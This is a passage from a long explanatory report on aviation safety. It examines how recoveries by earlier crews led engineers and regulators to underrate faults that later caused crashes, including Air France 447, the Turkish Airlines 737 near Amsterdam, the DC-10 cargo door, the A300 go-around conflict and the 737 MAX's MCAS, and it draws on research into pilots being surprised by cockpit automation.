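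The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had all treated the existence of a procedure as a reason to consider the risk under control, as long as no known event involved a large departure from the flight path. Technical work on the probes could make the failure rarer, but it could not reveal that crews were not using the procedure, and nobody treated that as a separate risk. In the three-factor formula, the new probes would have lowered the fault rate and left the crew failure probability unchanged.

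In what the investigators call the safety model, any assessment that relies on pilots assumes that they can first steady the aircraft and then quickly work out which procedure applies. The crew of flight 447 did neither. Losing control of the flight path made them even less likely to understand the original problem, so one moment of confusion was enough to prevent both steps. The investigators said that the accident had not borne out the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the failure's "major" classification, and that confirming the classification would take more study of how crews behave in service. They did not say that the failure belonged in a higher class.

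### Two saves in two days on one Boeing 737

On 25 February 2009, three months before the Air France crash, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and came down in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes earlier recoveries that match the crash even more closely, because they involved the same aircraft.

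The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The autothrottle normally uses the left-hand one. During the approach, while the aircraft was still close to 2,000 feet up, this altimeter gave a height of minus eight feet and marked the reading as valid. The autothrottle therefore went into the mode it uses just before touchdown and closed the throttles. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which gave the correct height, so it kept following the path to the runway and raised the nose to make up for the falling speed. The pilots did not notice until a stall warning went off at 460 feet.

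The flight recorder held data from the previous flights. On 23 February, as the aircraft descended through 500 feet towards London Heathrow, the left altimeter showed a negative height and the throttles closed. The crew disconnected the autothrottle after four seconds and landed. The next day, on an approach to Damascus, the same thing happened at about 2,500 feet. The autothrottle stayed in the landing mode for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the throttles went forward again. The crew then switched the autothrottle back on. Ten seconds later it went into the landing mode again, and they disconnected it and left it off.

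Both flights count as recoveries, but the Heathrow crew caught the fault almost at once, while the Damascus crew apparently did not understand it well enough to leave the autothrottle off. Neither crew wrote the problem down, explaining that they could not reproduce it on the ground or that it had not recurred on the return flight. The pilots who flew to Amsterdam on the third day had no way of knowing about either event.

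Pilots had long left such faults out of their reports. In the ten months before the crash, the aircraft's recorder logged 148 false altimeter heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots reported only a small share of them. Some of the false heights were too large to appear on the pilots' displays, and many had no noticeable effect. After the crash, two other European airlines searched their data or maintenance records, and one found 17 comparable incidents on a single aircraft, none of which its crews had reported.

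Boeing knew of the fault. In June 2004 its Safety Review Board discussed two flights from the previous year on which the throttles had closed in the same way, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that there was no safety problem. It thought the fault very unlikely below 500 feet, and it assumed that pilots would have enough warnings to step in and land safely. The two 2003 flights were consistent with that assumption.

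The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and held that Boeing should at least have told airlines and pilots. The pilots' manuals did not explain what a faulty left altimeter would do to the autothrottle. In 2004, Boeing had barred crews from using the associated autothrottle for the approach if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, but no such rule covered an altimeter that failed in flight.

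Boeing's figures also made the problem look small. By the end of 2008, it had seven reports of throttles closing for this reason in more than 40 million flight hours, well below the rate that would have warranted action. But many events went unreported, like the two in February 2009. Dividing by all flight hours also understated the risk, because the fault can only close the throttles during an approach. If a three-hour flight includes ten minutes of approach, the rate per hour of approach is 18 times the rate per flight hour. The Dutch Safety Board suggested that regulators consider calculating such risks by phase of flight.

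From 2006, new 737s also came with a partial remedy, software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. The software would not run on about 1,200 older aircraft with a different make of autothrottle, including the one that crashed, and no authority required it on the rest. In later tests, the software could not always prevent the fault.

The third crew failed partly because their circumstances hid the problem. Air traffic control had lined them up close to the runway and above the normal approach path, so they needed to slow down and descend, which made closed throttles look right. The captain was also instructing a first officer who was new to the route, and the crew were still working through the landing checklist at a height where they should have finished it or abandoned the approach. The earlier crews had met the same fault in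 circumstances that did not hide it in this way.

On 2 March 2009, five days after the crash, Boeing's Safety Review Board concluded that the fault was a safety issue after all. The board had examined the same mechanism in 2004, but the crash had now shown that a crew could miss the signs. Four more 737 crews met the fault between April and September that year. All of them took over within ten seconds, and their speed was never more than four knots too low. They may have reacted so quickly because Boeing had by then written to every airline that flew the 737.

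### A cargo door and a go-around lever

In both of the 2009 accidents, engineers had judged the danger partly by how well earlier crews had coped. A crash can also follow a recovery when investigators have understood and reported the fault, as happened with the DC-10, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s. This fault had nothing to do with automation. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open as the aircraft climbed away from Detroit. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor, damaging the control cables that ran through it to the tail. The captain, Bryce McCormick, lost the use of the rudder and much of his control over pitch. He had used a simulator to practise controlling the DC-10 with its engines, and he used differences in thrust to help steer it back to Detroit. All 67 people on board survived.

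The NTSB found that ground staff could force the door's handle shut when the latches had not fully closed, so the door looked locked. Within a month it asked the FAA to require a lock whose handle could not reach the closed position unless the latches were secure. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the hold, so that if a door did open, the difference in pressure would not break the floor.

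The FAA did not order either change. Its administrator reached an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which sent the airlines service bulletins instead. The bulletins called for an improved lock and a small window for checking the locking pins, but no change to the floor. On 3 March 1974, the same door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had just left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. The factory's records listed the lock improvements on this aircraft as done, but the work was incomplete.

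McCormick was skilled, but he was also lucky. His aircraft carried only 56 passengers, whereas the Turkish one was nearly full, and the heavier load probably made its floor collapse more completely. The French commission that investigated the crash concluded that the risks had been evident since the 1972 event, but that no effective correction had followed. The FAA then required changes to the door and the floor.

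The A300 sequence is closer to the main subject because it involved a conflict between pilots and an autopilot. When pilots abandon a landing, they select a go-around mode, which adds thrust and makes the aircraft climb. On the A300-600 and the related A310, pushing the control column forward in this mode did not disconnect the autopilot. Instead, the autopilot countered the push by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to raise the nose. Pushing harder put the aircraft further out of balance, until its nose pitched up sharply.

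Three crews had survived this conflict between pilot and autopilot, or one very like it, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In 1991, an A310 of the East German airline Interflug climbed steeply and stalled several times over Moscow before its pilots regained control. Airbus warned operators in its manuals. In June 1993 it also offered a modification, which it classed as recommended, that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard enough on the column. China Airlines judged the modification not urgent and planned to have it done when the flight control computers next needed repair.

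On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600 accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The crew engaged the autopilot and kept pushing the nose down to continue the landing. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Japanese accident commission listed many crew errors. Its causes also included Airbus's failure to make the modification mandatory and the French authorities' failure to order it promptly. The authorities ordered it a few months after the crash.

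### Were these cases chosen because they ended badly?

Crews have recovered from faults that later caused crashes, but these recoveries are hard to recognize as warnings beforehand, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Looking back from a crash, you will often find a similar earlier event that seems like an obvious warning. At the time, it was one report among a great many, and a reader would have needed a good reason to single it out. Boeing receives about 400,000 reports of technical problems a year, of which some 13,000 concern the generation of 737s involved in the Amsterdam crash. In 2008 it had 2,569 reports about their radio altimeters alone. In 15 of those the fault affected the automatic flight system, and in two it closed the throttles.

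The four sequences also can't be used to estimate how often a recovery is followed by a crash, because that would require a count of all recoveries, including the many that were followed by nothing worse. They can show how the people responsible came to leave a serious weakness in place.

Some flights that ended without a death did lead to a correction, including flights on the A330. Around 2000, airlines reported fluctuating or missing speed readings on A330s with an earlier make of probe. In August 2001 the French authorities ordered its replacement by the end of 2003, although no A330 had crashed for this reason. They also had Airbus add the memory items to the procedure. The correction was incomplete because the permitted replacements included the Thales model that was on flight 447, and incidents began again with the new probes.

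In 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, a Boeing 737, suddenly swung and rolled to the right as it approached Richmond, Virginia. The captain held the aircraft with the other controls and uneven engine thrust until the rudder returned to normal, and he landed safely. Two 737s had already crashed after unexplained rolls, at Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people. The NTSB could now interview a surviving crew and examine an undamaged aircraft. In 1999 it concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the wrong way in all three cases. The FAA required a redesigned valve and later a new rudder control system. The recovery clearly helped to expose the fault, but two crashes had already made the investigation urgent.

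In 2008, **Qantas 72**, an A330 cruising off Western Australia, pitched down violently twice because one of its three air data units sent false spikes in its readings of the airflow angle and the flight control computers acted on them. The pilots regained control each time and diverted to a nearby airfield. More than a hundred people were injured, some seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found a flaw in how the computers filtered such data. Airbus sent airlines a new procedure within days and then rewrote the software for the whole fleet.

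**SmartLynx at Tallinn (2018).** During a training flight in an A320, the computers that control pitch kept dropping out, and the instructor kept resetting them. Each reset was a small recovery, and because each one worked, the crew continued the practice landings until the fault became dangerous. After one touchdown the aircraft lost its normal pitch control, rose, sank back and struck the runway, damaging both engines. The crew used thrust and the manual trim wheel to bring it back around to land. All seven people on board survived, but the aircraft never flew again. Estonian investigators traced the fault to unsuitable oil in a mechanism in the tail, and found that a flaw in the backup computers' logic had kept them from taking over. Airbus changed the software.

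**The A320 recall (2025).** On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring some of the people on board. EASA reported that the autopilot stayed engaged throughout and that the aircraft lost little height. The automation therefore corrected the upset, so this was not a recovery by the definition used so far. The crew then diverted. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a flight control computer. Four weeks after the event, EASA ordered airlines to change the software or the computer before flying the affected aircraft again. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft.

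### Why some safe landings led to a correction

The recoveries differed most visibly in how much harm the incidents caused. Qantas 72 put people in hospital, the Tallinn flight ended with the aircraft destroyed, and Eastwind 517 resembled two earlier crashes. In the recoveries before Air France 447 and the Amsterdam crash, crews typically had a few uncomfortable minutes and then landed normally. This fits research by Madsen and his colleagues, who found that airlines changed their practices after near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious.

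But visible harm can't be the whole explanation. The DC-10 that returned to Detroit with a door missing and a hole in the cabin floor was among the most visibly damaged aircraft a crew has saved, and investigators identified the remedy unusually quickly. The Interflug A310 stalled repeatedly over Moscow. In both cases, people saw the danger but still corrected it too slowly.

The engineers' expectations of pilots seem to have mattered at least as much. For the blocked probes, the false altimeter and the go-around conflict, they could leave the aircraft unchanged and rely on the crew to notice the problem and take the right action. Every safe landing appeared to confirm that this was enough. The failures on Qantas 72 and the JetBlue flight were harder to dismiss in this way, because the flight computers had moved the controls suddenly, without any warning a pilot could act on. In its 2025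 order, EASA reasoned from the worst case, a control movement large enough to overload the aircraft's structure, after which no procedure can help a crew. The actual loss of height was small and had little influence on the decision.

A correction also had to reach every aircraft, and the two groups differ most clearly on this point. Before each of the four crashes, somebody had designed at least a partial remedy but left it optional. The A330 had a newer probe, the 737 a comparison of altimeters, the DC-10 an improved lock and the A300 an autopilot modification. Airlines fitted these when it suited them or could not fit them, and in the DC-10's case the factory signed for work it had not finished. After Eastwind 517, Qantas 72 and the JetBlue flight, regulators issued orders. An order is no guarantee, as the A330's replacement probes showed, but it does not depend on each airline's view of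 how urgent the problem is.

Eight sequences chosen for their prominence are too few to measure how much each of these differences mattered. The history of Qantas 72 comes closer to a controlled comparison. The air data unit that failed in October 2008 had sent out similar false data on the same aircraft in September 2006. That time, the flight controls did not react, the flight continued normally, and the flaw in the computers remained.

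## What did the 737 MAX safety assessments assume about pilots?

Boeing wrote down how it expected pilots to respond if a new automatic system on the 737 MAX activated without cause. Within two years of the aircraft's first passenger flight, three crews faced that malfunction. One landed safely, and the other two crashed, killing 346 people. These flights allow an unusually direct comparison between what engineers assumed about pilots and what pilots did.

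### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. The engine casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this tendency. It worked as follows:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. MCAS used only one of the two on any given flight.
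2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and that vane gave a high enough reading, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. One such movement could last about ten seconds.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. (To trim an aircraft is to set the stabiliser so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the controls.)
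4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go of the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A vane stuck at a high reading could keep this cycle going for the rest of the flight. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, the pilot's use of the trim switches reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. A pilot who undid the whole movement each time would be safe but would have to keep correcting, while one who undid only part of it would end up a little further nose-down after each cycle.

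Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, it raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees, out of a total nose-down travel of 4.2 degrees. If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the remaining half-degrees add up, and the fifth movement drives the stabiliser to its stop.

Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was operating. Pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches between the seats, but they would then have to turn a wheel by hand to trim.

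### Four assumptions and a "major" failure

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of an unwanted MCAS movement included four assumptions:

1. Pilots will readily recognise the movement and can counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Doing so will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming.
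4. Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight control failures on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. KNKT gives the expected reaction time as three seconds. Boeing reasoned that a pilot could hold the nose up with the control column alone, and that the cutout switches were available but unnecessary. It therefore classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure condition.

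That classification made the single vane acceptable and spared Boeing a detailed failure analysis, which could have drawn attention to the dependence on one sensor. KNKT later made a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the time of the first crash, the fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, and one sensor had failed in this way, which suggests a rate of about one in a million hours for each sensor. A single failure is a poor basis for a rate, but this one would be well within the limit for a major condition and ten times too frequent for a hazardous one.

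Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, and watching how pilots responded. But it did not simulate the false high reading from the vane that could cause this movement. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It makes the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's, and it brings up alerts about both. The simulator pilots had only one problem, which they could identify from the moving trim wheel beside them, whereas an airline crew would have several, most of them starting before MCAS moved the stabiliser. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not examined how this combination would affect which procedure pilots turned to first.

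The tests also did not include repeated MCAS activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed this possibility and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilot would trim away each movement. It is less clear whether they tested the larger movement. KNKT wrote in its analysis that the simulator tests never went beyond 0.6 degrees, but elsewhere in the same report it described a low-speed test at the full limit, which Boeing rated as minor.

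The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes June 2016 emails in which Boeing employees raised possible problems with MCAS. One employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. Another asked whether a test pilot's difficulty with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue and was told that it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

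The committee also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and called the result catastrophic. The test showed that the hazard class depended on a few seconds of reaction time, which was a good reason to find out how long ordinary crews would take to respond with all the other warnings going off. A single response is not enough to estimate how often airline crews would be slow.

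The fourth assumption relied on an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which tells pilots to use the cutout switches. Crews first had to recognise that they had a runaway. In a typical runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, and started again after a pause. Pilots also had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight manual, arguing that it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and the FAA agreed.

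### The same fault on two consecutive flights

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that had been showing airspeed and altitude faults. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a US repair shop had miscalibrated it. The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night as flight 043 and took off the next morning as flight 610.

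| | Flight 043 (landed) | Flight 610 (crashed) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty 737 MAX pilot | Two pilots |
| Knowledge of earlier faults | The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer | The voice recorder picked up no discussion of them |
| Pilot at the controls | The first officer, from soon after take-off | The captain, then the first officer for about the last minute |
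| Response to MCAS | Electric trim, then the cutout switches after 12 activations | Electric trim only, against more than 20 activations |
| Air traffic control | The captain made an urgency call and asked to fly straight ahead | No urgency call; the controller gave eight headings to fly |

On flight 043, the stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain realised his own instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were right. Soon the first officer found the control column too heavy to hold. The captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, decided it was a runaway and switched off its motor. By then about 3 minutes and 40 seconds had passed. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, the nose-down movements returned almost at once, and he switched it off again.

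Accounts differ on how much the third pilot did. The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) cites two people familiar with the investigation, who said he diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. Swaragita (2019), in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight*, reported the next day that investigators had confirmed he was in the cockpit. KNKT's final report gives him a smaller role, saying that he told the captain the aircraft was diving, raised the question of turning back, and later helped monitor the flight, the radio and the checklists. KNKT credits the captain with deciding to use the cutout switches.

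Even the smaller part attributed to the third pilot may have been decisive, because he noticed the dive while the captain was looking down for a handbook. An ordinary two-pilot crew has nobody free to do that. The recovery was therefore weaker evidence about such crews than it would seem to anyone who didn't know he was there. Indonesia's preliminary report, published a month after the crash, did not mention him.

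After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeeds and altitudes had disagreed and that a warning light for the control system had come on. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought was a result of the airspeed problem. He also left out the runaway stabiliser and the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position by then. His separate online safety report did mention that the automatic trim was "running to the wrong direction", but he attributed this to the difference in airspeeds. The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, about two hours after flight 610 crashed.

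The engineer in Jakarta, working from the log, flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the captain's instruments, ran a test and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting instructions for the logged faults did not call for a check of the angle-of-attack sensor's readings. A cockpit alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed would have led to that check, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had known of the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

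On flight 610, the captain controlled the aircraft for several minutes by trimming the nose back up each time MCAS moved it down. The first officer was struggling with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. He did not carry out its memory items, and he began reading the checklist more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for them. The captain then asked him to take control but did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow even for short periods, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

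The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on either flight, including flight 043, which landed. As Boeing had assumed, both crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds of the first MCAS movement. But they did not consistently trim away the remaining force or quickly recognise a runaway stabiliser. Anyone who had studied flight 043's data that night would have seen that the crew took minutes to do what Boeing expected in seconds, and regained normal control only by using switches that Boeing considered unnecessary.

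After the crash, the earlier landing could also suggest that pilots were able to handle the failures. In November 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the data indicated flight 610 had been controllable, and noted that another crew had landed with identical failures. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told the magazine he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. His question was fair, but it focuses on the difference between the crews, when both had needed far more than the assessment said they would.

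### One crew in a hundred

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. The directive listed the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to respond with the runaway stabiliser procedure, leaving the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. It did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a further message on 10 November. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the name was not in the pilots' manuals and might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was insufficient because it left pilots without a proper understanding of the system and because the signs of an MCAS fault differed from those of an ordinary runaway.

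The FAA then estimated how many fatal accidents would occur if Boeing never corrected the software. FlightGlobal reports that the agency finished this analysis on 3 December, and that it assumed the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft and 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive successfully. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* adds that success meant reacting correctly within ten seconds. The FAA projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, with about 2,900 deaths.

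If the number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews that fail, as in the three-factor formula, the FAA's total implies that crews would encounter the fault about 1,540 times, or roughly once for every three aircraft built. Under the same assumption, doubling the probability that a crew fails would double the total.

| Crew failure probability | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Deaths | Chance of a crash in the first eight months |
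|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15.4 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 29,000 | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 145,000 | 66% |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that 300 aircraft keep flying for eight months while Boeing rewrites the software, each aircraft would serve for 30 years, and the fault is equally likely at any time. But it helps explain why the FAA let the MAX fly. Dickson said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require a fix. With a failure probability of 1 in 100, waiting some months might look tolerable. At 1 in 10, the chance of another crash before the new software arrived would be nearly one in five.

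When the FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover from the fault, it knew of two crews that had faced it, and one of them had crashed. At that failure rate, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights was only 2%. At 1 in 10 it was 19%, and at 1 in 2 it was 75%. The engineer in the earlier example, who already trusted crews to succeed 99 times in 100, would have raised the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 50 after one save and one crash. That change alone would have doubled the FAA's estimated total to about 30 accidents. Someone who started with no opinion would have estimated a failure rate of 1 in 2.

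Two flights are a very small sample, and a biased one. They involved the same aircraft and the same sensor, and investigators knew about the first only because the second had crashed. Most importantly, neither crew had read the directive, and the FAA was estimating how crews would do after reading it. It was reasonable to expect a warning to help, but the figure of 1 in 100 could be right only if it helped a great deal.

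### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Shortly afterward, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker started, and once the pilots had retracted the flaps and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.

The captain trimmed back only part of that movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. He fully reversed the new movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed and used the cutout switches, the central step in the FAA's directive, which flight 610's crew never took.

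The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew confirmed that manual trim, which uses a hand wheel, was not working. The engines had stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At such speeds, the airflow can press on the tail too hard for a pilot to turn the wheel.

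About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed two brief nose-up movements of the electric trim, which suggests that the pilots had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

The FAA's directive noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before turning the motor off. On flight 302, that optional step was essential. The crew would have passed a safety assessment based only on whether pilots would use the right switches.

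If 99 in 100 warned crews could handle the fault, there was a 1-in-100 chance of a crash the first time a warned crew was known to face it. Other occasions may have gone unreported, but Boeing's records of stick shaker activations from 2001 to 2018 include only one MAX flight that landed afterwards, flight 043. The FAA completed a new risk analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

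### How much was due to the crews and the maintenance?

Boeing and the FAA had reasons for relying on pilots. One FAA official said, "Pilots are part of the system", and every airliner's safety assessment treats them that way. Boeing says that its risk analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that an FAA review board had considered the bulletin and the directive sufficient until the new software was ready. Both organisations had told pilots about the fault within ten days of the first crash, and Boeing was working on a permanent fix. This response was faster than the response to the blocked probes on the A330.

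People outside Boeing also made serious mistakes. KNKT lists nine contributing factors for flight 610, five of which concern the aircraft's design, certification or manuals. The other four are the wrongly calibrated sensor, the doubtful test after its installation, the incomplete log entry, and the crew's handling of the emergency. The engineer in Bali gave investigators photographs as proof that he had tested the new sensor, but they showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB deliberately fitted a misaligned sensor, the same test detected it. The first officer's instructors had repeatedly noted problems with his aircraft handling, and extra training had not corrected them.

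Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crew. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report included too little about the pilots. The NTSB argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. France's BEA also thought the report should have examined the crew's performance more closely.

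These criticisms are probably right. Better maintenance would have kept the bad sensor off the Lion Air jet, and a crew that trimmed fully, reduced thrust and then used the cutout switches could have survived either flight. But the criticisms do little to justify the safety assessments. An airliner will undergo careless repairs and be flown by struggling first officers during its service life, and Boeing had assumed that handling the fault would take no exceptional skill. If a first officer with a weak training record could not do it, the assumption was wrong for at least some of the pilots airlines employed.

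Boeing's corrected software relies much less on pilots. MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can overcome with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes the fault rarer, and the other two changes leave the crew with far less to do when it occurs.

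## Why do trained pilots fail when automation surprises them?

The first Lion Air crew took more than three minutes to diagnose a problem that Boeing had expected pilots to diagnose within seconds, and the second crew never did. Research on pilots and automation, most of it older than the 737 MAX, suggests that such slowness is fairly normal. Automation regularly does things that pilots don't expect, and pilots who handle an expected failure well often handle the same failure worse when it surprises them.

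### How a crew loses track of the automation

Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits for NASA in the 1980s, found that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. In his surveys of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand.

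Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a follow-up survey sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% said there were still modes or features they did not understand. Among those with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% said the automation still surprised them. The percentages may be too high, because pilots with an incident to describe were perhaps more likely to reply. The pilots' accounts were more useful than the percentages because they showed how the surprises happened.

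Part of the trouble was the number of modes. A 737-300 pilot could change altitude in at least five ways. In some modes, the autothrottle holds the speed while the autopilot keeps the aircraft on a set path. In others, the engines stay at a fixed thrust, often idle, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the speed. A pilot who mistakes one kind of mode for the other will wrongly predict what the aircraft will do when it slows down.

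Modes can also change without a command. For example, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears its chosen altitude. Pilots filed 28 reports of such changes. Most often, they had chosen a fixed rate of climb or descent, and the system dropped that rate and switched to a mode that protected the speed when it drifted too far from its target.

The signs of a change are small and scattered over several displays. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) paraphrases one pilot as saying that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". Some displays are also easy to misread. On one aircraft, pilots entered a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees in the same window, where the two looked almost alike. This kind of mix-up may have caused the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg,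 which killed 87 people.

Pilots can catch small signs if they know when to look for them. Knowing when to look requires a good mental model of how the modes work and how one leads to another. Training often leaves gaps in that model. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a certain number of basic modes and that pilots "learn the rest of the system on the line", meaning while carrying passengers.

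Pilots who don't fully understand the automation and miss a small sign will usually discover their mistake only when the aircraft does something odd. In one report, a controller told a 737 crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did not correct the cruising altitude in the flight management computer, and the aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started down. By the time they had worked out why and begun the descent, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. This crew was high enough to have time to recover, but a crew that makes the same discovery near the ground may not be.

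### Two mode errors that ended in crashes

A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of the automation but is wrong in its current state. Sarter and Woods cite the example of an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in February 1990, killing 92 people.

During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude, which is normally harmless. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, so the autopilot had already begun to level off, and the change switched it to open descent mode. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot lowered the nose to maintain speed. The A320 had two other, more direct ways to enter this mode. Sarter and Woods think the pilot probably didn't expect this one and so had no reason to check the mode display. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle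 it was too late to recover.

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 began with a similar misunderstanding. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying, a captain still training on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change. The crew had set an altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

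In the mode the 777 was in, pulling back the thrust levers put the autothrottle on "hold", where it stayed switched on but did not move them. In most other modes, it would have added thrust again once the speed fell too low. The captain believed it was still controlling the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target, hit the seawall in front of the runway and broke apart. Three of the 307 people on board died.

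The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor the speed. It found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot also contributed, as did their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

Three years earlier, the same logic had surprised an FAA test pilot on the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle works the same way. On a test flight, he saw the speed keep falling below the selected value while the autothrottle did nothing. He recovered and reported his concern. Boeing added a note to the 787's manual but kept the logic, which was consistent with its other aircraft. The design weakness was still there when a less experienced 777 pilot encountered it close to the ground.

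### What pilots know, and what they look at

Sarter and Woods also ran a simulator study to find out how common such gaps in understanding were. Twenty airline pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the type, and six were finishing their training for it. An observer recorded what they did and asked questions at quiet moments.

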